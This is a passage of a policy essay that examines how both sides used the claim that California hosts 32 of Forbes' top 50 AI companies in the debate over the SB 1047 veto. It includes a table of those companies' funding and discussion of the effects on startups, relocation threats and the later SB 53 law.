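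Marginal Revolution's *Newsom vetoes AI bill* quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which an unnamed person with knowledge of Newsom's thinking gives the official explanation, that he wanted a framework covering models of every size. A person briefing reporters on the governor's behalf would probably say that whether or not it was true.

Newsom's decision to sign SB 53 in 2025 is better evidence. That law applies to developers of the most advanced models and, like SB 1047, doesn't cover small, specialised ones. Ball was right that Newsom meant to regulate. But if the omission of small models was a decisive objection in 2024, it no longer was a year later, which favours Mowshowitz's reading. Concern for the industry fits both the veto and the signing better, because SB 53 requires much less of companies than SB 1047 did. If that was his motive, California's lead mattered to the veto even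 though he didn't give it as a reason in the letter.

### How many of the 32 could have built a covered model

In its simplest form, the economic argument holds only if the bill would have burdened the companies that make up California's lead. The bill's main duties applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Forbes' *The AI 50 2024* (2024) lists how much each company had raised from investors, which gives a rough idea of how many could have afforded to train such a model.

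| Total raised by April 2024 | Number | Californian companies on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Under $100 million | 12 | Baseten, Cleanlab, Codeium, Kumo.AI, LangChain, Midjourney, Pika, Replicate, Rosebud AI, Tome, Unstructured, Vannevar Labs |
| $100 million to $200 million | 7 | AssemblyAI, Character.AI, Cresta, Harvey, Perplexity, Sierra, Writer |
| $200 million to $1 billion | 9 | Adept, Anyscale, Cerebras Systems, Figure AI, Glean, Insitro, Notion, Scale AI, Together AI |
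| Over $1 billion | 4 | Anduril, Anthropic, Databricks, OpenAI |

Twelve of the 32 companies had each raised less than one covered model would have cost. Together, the twelve had raised $613 million, less than the robot maker Figure AI had raised alone. Another seven would have had to spend more than half of all the money they had raised on a single model.

Most of the richer companies weren't in the business of training large general-purpose models either. Forbes describes only three of the 32 (Adept, Anthropic and OpenAI) as an "AI model developer". The label summarizes what a company sells, and others on the list, such as Midjourney, also train models. Still, the number with both the money and a clear reason to build a covered model was probably closer to three than to 32.

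Funding is only a rough guide to what a company can spend. Midjourney had raised no funding, but it earns money from its customers. A cloud provider can also give a startup free or discounted computing power, which the bill would have valued at average market prices. Any of these companies might have raised more money later. But a startup has to pay its staff and can rarely put all its money into one training run.

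A company could also have come under the bill more cheaply by fine-tuning another developer's covered model. The 3 × 10^25 operations of fine-tuning that triggered a developer's duties would have cost $30 million at one dollar per 10^18 operations. Ten of the twelve companies with the least funding had raised at least that much, though Cleanlab would have had to spend all the money it had raised and LangChain nearly all of its own.

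### Startups that build on other companies' models

The bill's opponents had a better argument, which was that the law could hurt even startups below the threshold if it made large developers more reluctant to release models. Six of the 32 companies sell tools for developing or running AI models and applications (Anyscale, Baseten, LangChain, Replicate, Together AI and Unstructured), and others, such as Notion, build AI into their own products. All of these companies could suffer, so 32 is a more relevant count than three for this argument.

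Fei-Fei Li, whom Newsom later chose to help lead his working group, criticized the bill in *'The Godmother of AI' says California's well-intended AI bill will harm...* (Li, 2024). She argued that developers cannot foresee every use of their models, so liability for misuse would make them "pull back and act defensively". She also feared that programmers would hesitate to build on a model that its maker could shut down, and that students and academics would lose the open models they learn from.

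Two Californian members of Congress, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), made a related point about competition. They expected the bill to push developers towards keeping their models closed, even though small firms rely on open models to enter the market. They were not reassured that only a few large companies would have to comply, because those companies could then influence the regulators and protect their own position. Nancy Pelosi also presented the veto as a defence of small companies. In a statement that Mowshowitz quotes, she thanked Newsom for enabling "small entrepreneurs and academia – not big tech – to dominate". This is close to the opposite of Newsom's complaint that the bill left small models alone.

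The sponsors answered some of these objections in *Setting the Record Straight*, their reply to the House Democrats. They said the shutdown requirement covered only models within the original developer's control, so nobody would have had to delete a copy a programmer had already downloaded. They also pointed to the rule that made a company responsible for its own large-scale fine-tuning. CalChamber compared the bill to holding an engine's designer "automatically liable" for any dangerous car someone else built around it. That was wrong, because a developer who had taken reasonable care would not have been liable.

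But the sponsors' reply is incomplete, because the $100 million threshold wouldn't have protected startups from losing the free models they build on. A developer that published a covered model would have kept some responsibility for cheap modifications, which anyone can make without telling the developer. Mark Lemley, a law professor interviewed for Stanford Law School's *Is a "Rogue AI" Catastrophe Coming?*, thought compliance would remain a significant burden for open-source developers even after the amendments. A cautious company might have decided not to publish its largest models.

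Mowshowitz used share prices to judge how big the loss would have been. On the day of the Dreamforce remarks, the bill's chances on the prediction market Polymarket fell from 46 to 20 per cent, but he saw no substantial movement in the stocks of the large technology companies that day or on the first trading day after the veto. He concluded that investors didn't expect the bill to do much harm to AI in general, because a big slowdown in AI progress would have hurt the chip company Nvidia.

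The test is a good idea, but it could only detect a large effect. If the bill had threatened two per cent of Nvidia's value, a fall of 26 percentage points in the bill's chances would have raised the share price by about half a per cent, which is hard to distinguish from an ordinary day's movement. None of the 32 companies had listed shares, so the method can't measure the harm to them.

### The threat to leave

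Some opponents predicted that companies or their staff would leave California. OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener on 21 August that SB 1047 would "lead California's world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state". It also endorsed a warning from Representative Zoe Lofgren that companies might incorporate elsewhere or "simply not release models in California". Google said the bill would make the state "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill in California* (2024).

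Wiener called this a "tired argument". *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger* (Brice, 2024) reports his reply that the bill would also bind companies with headquarters elsewhere if they offered their services to Californians. This is a strong reply to the threat to move a head office, because OpenAI could have relocated to Texas and still had all the bill's duties unless it also gave up its Californian customers.

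It's weaker against Lofgren's other possibility, that a company would withhold a model from California. The company would escape the duties for that model but lose a very large market. Few companies would accept that loss for a commercial chatbot, but one that gives its models away would lose less. CalChamber argued that the state's reputation would also suffer, because investors would see it as hostile to innovation and put their money into other technology hubs. Such investors may not check whether the law also applies in Texas.

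A count of head offices would miss much of this. If OpenAI stayed in San Francisco but stopped releasing its best models to Californians, the state would still have 32 of the 50 companies.

### The same number on the other side

The bill's supporters used the figure too. On the day of the veto, its three sponsors, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, published *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). It said that "With 32 of the Forbes top 50 AI companies based in California," the decision was a setback for responsible AI "around the world". They meant that rules made in California matter more because so many of the companies are there, which makes the veto more harmful. CalChamber had used nearly the same number to argue that signing the bill would be more harmful.

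The sponsors' list of supporters also shows that the 32 companies had no common position, so the figure doesn't represent a single industry view of the bill. The list includes Notion, one of the 32, which sells productivity software with AI built in and is the kind of company that opponents said the bill would hurt. Brice names only its co-founder Simon Last as a supporter, so the endorsement may have been personal. Anthropic and OpenAI, also among the 32, had taken different sides.

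In May 2025 more than 30 Californian legislators from both parties, including Wiener, wrote to the leaders of the House of Representatives to oppose a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. The press release from Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's office, *Bipartisan Coalition Defends California's Role in Responsible AI Innovation* (2025), describes California as "home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies" and credits it with a thoughtful approach to regulation. Newsom had used these words eight months earlier when he vetoed Wiener's bill, and Wiener was now among the people using them to defend the state's right to regulate.

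The California Governor's Office used the figure again when Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, under the heading "California's AI dominance". Newsom said the state had "proven" that it could protect communities while the industry continued to thrive. SB 53 can't have been the proof, because it had not yet taken effect. At most, the figure showed that California's narrower AI laws hadn't driven the companies away.

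The threat to leave was less prominent in OpenAI (2025), the company's letter to Newsom that August. In it, OpenAI asked California to align its rules with emerging global standards, and noted that the European Union's code of practice, which the company intended to sign, already created requirements similar to many that California was considering. Moving to another American state would not change those European commitments.

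SB 53 came into force in January 2026. About a month later, Wiener said it was too soon to judge the law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*. The Forbes list published that April included 33 Californian companies, one more than in 2024, and OpenAI was still among them. This is some evidence against a rapid exodus, at least under a law of this kind.

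It is much weaker evidence about SB 1047. SB 53 mainly requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Unlike SB 1047, it has no shutdown requirement or compulsory annual audit, and it doesn't forbid the release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk. The annual count is also a poor way to detect departures, since Californian newcomers can replace companies that have left. Tracking the original 32 companies would be a better test, though it would still miss founders who chose to start their companies elsewhere.
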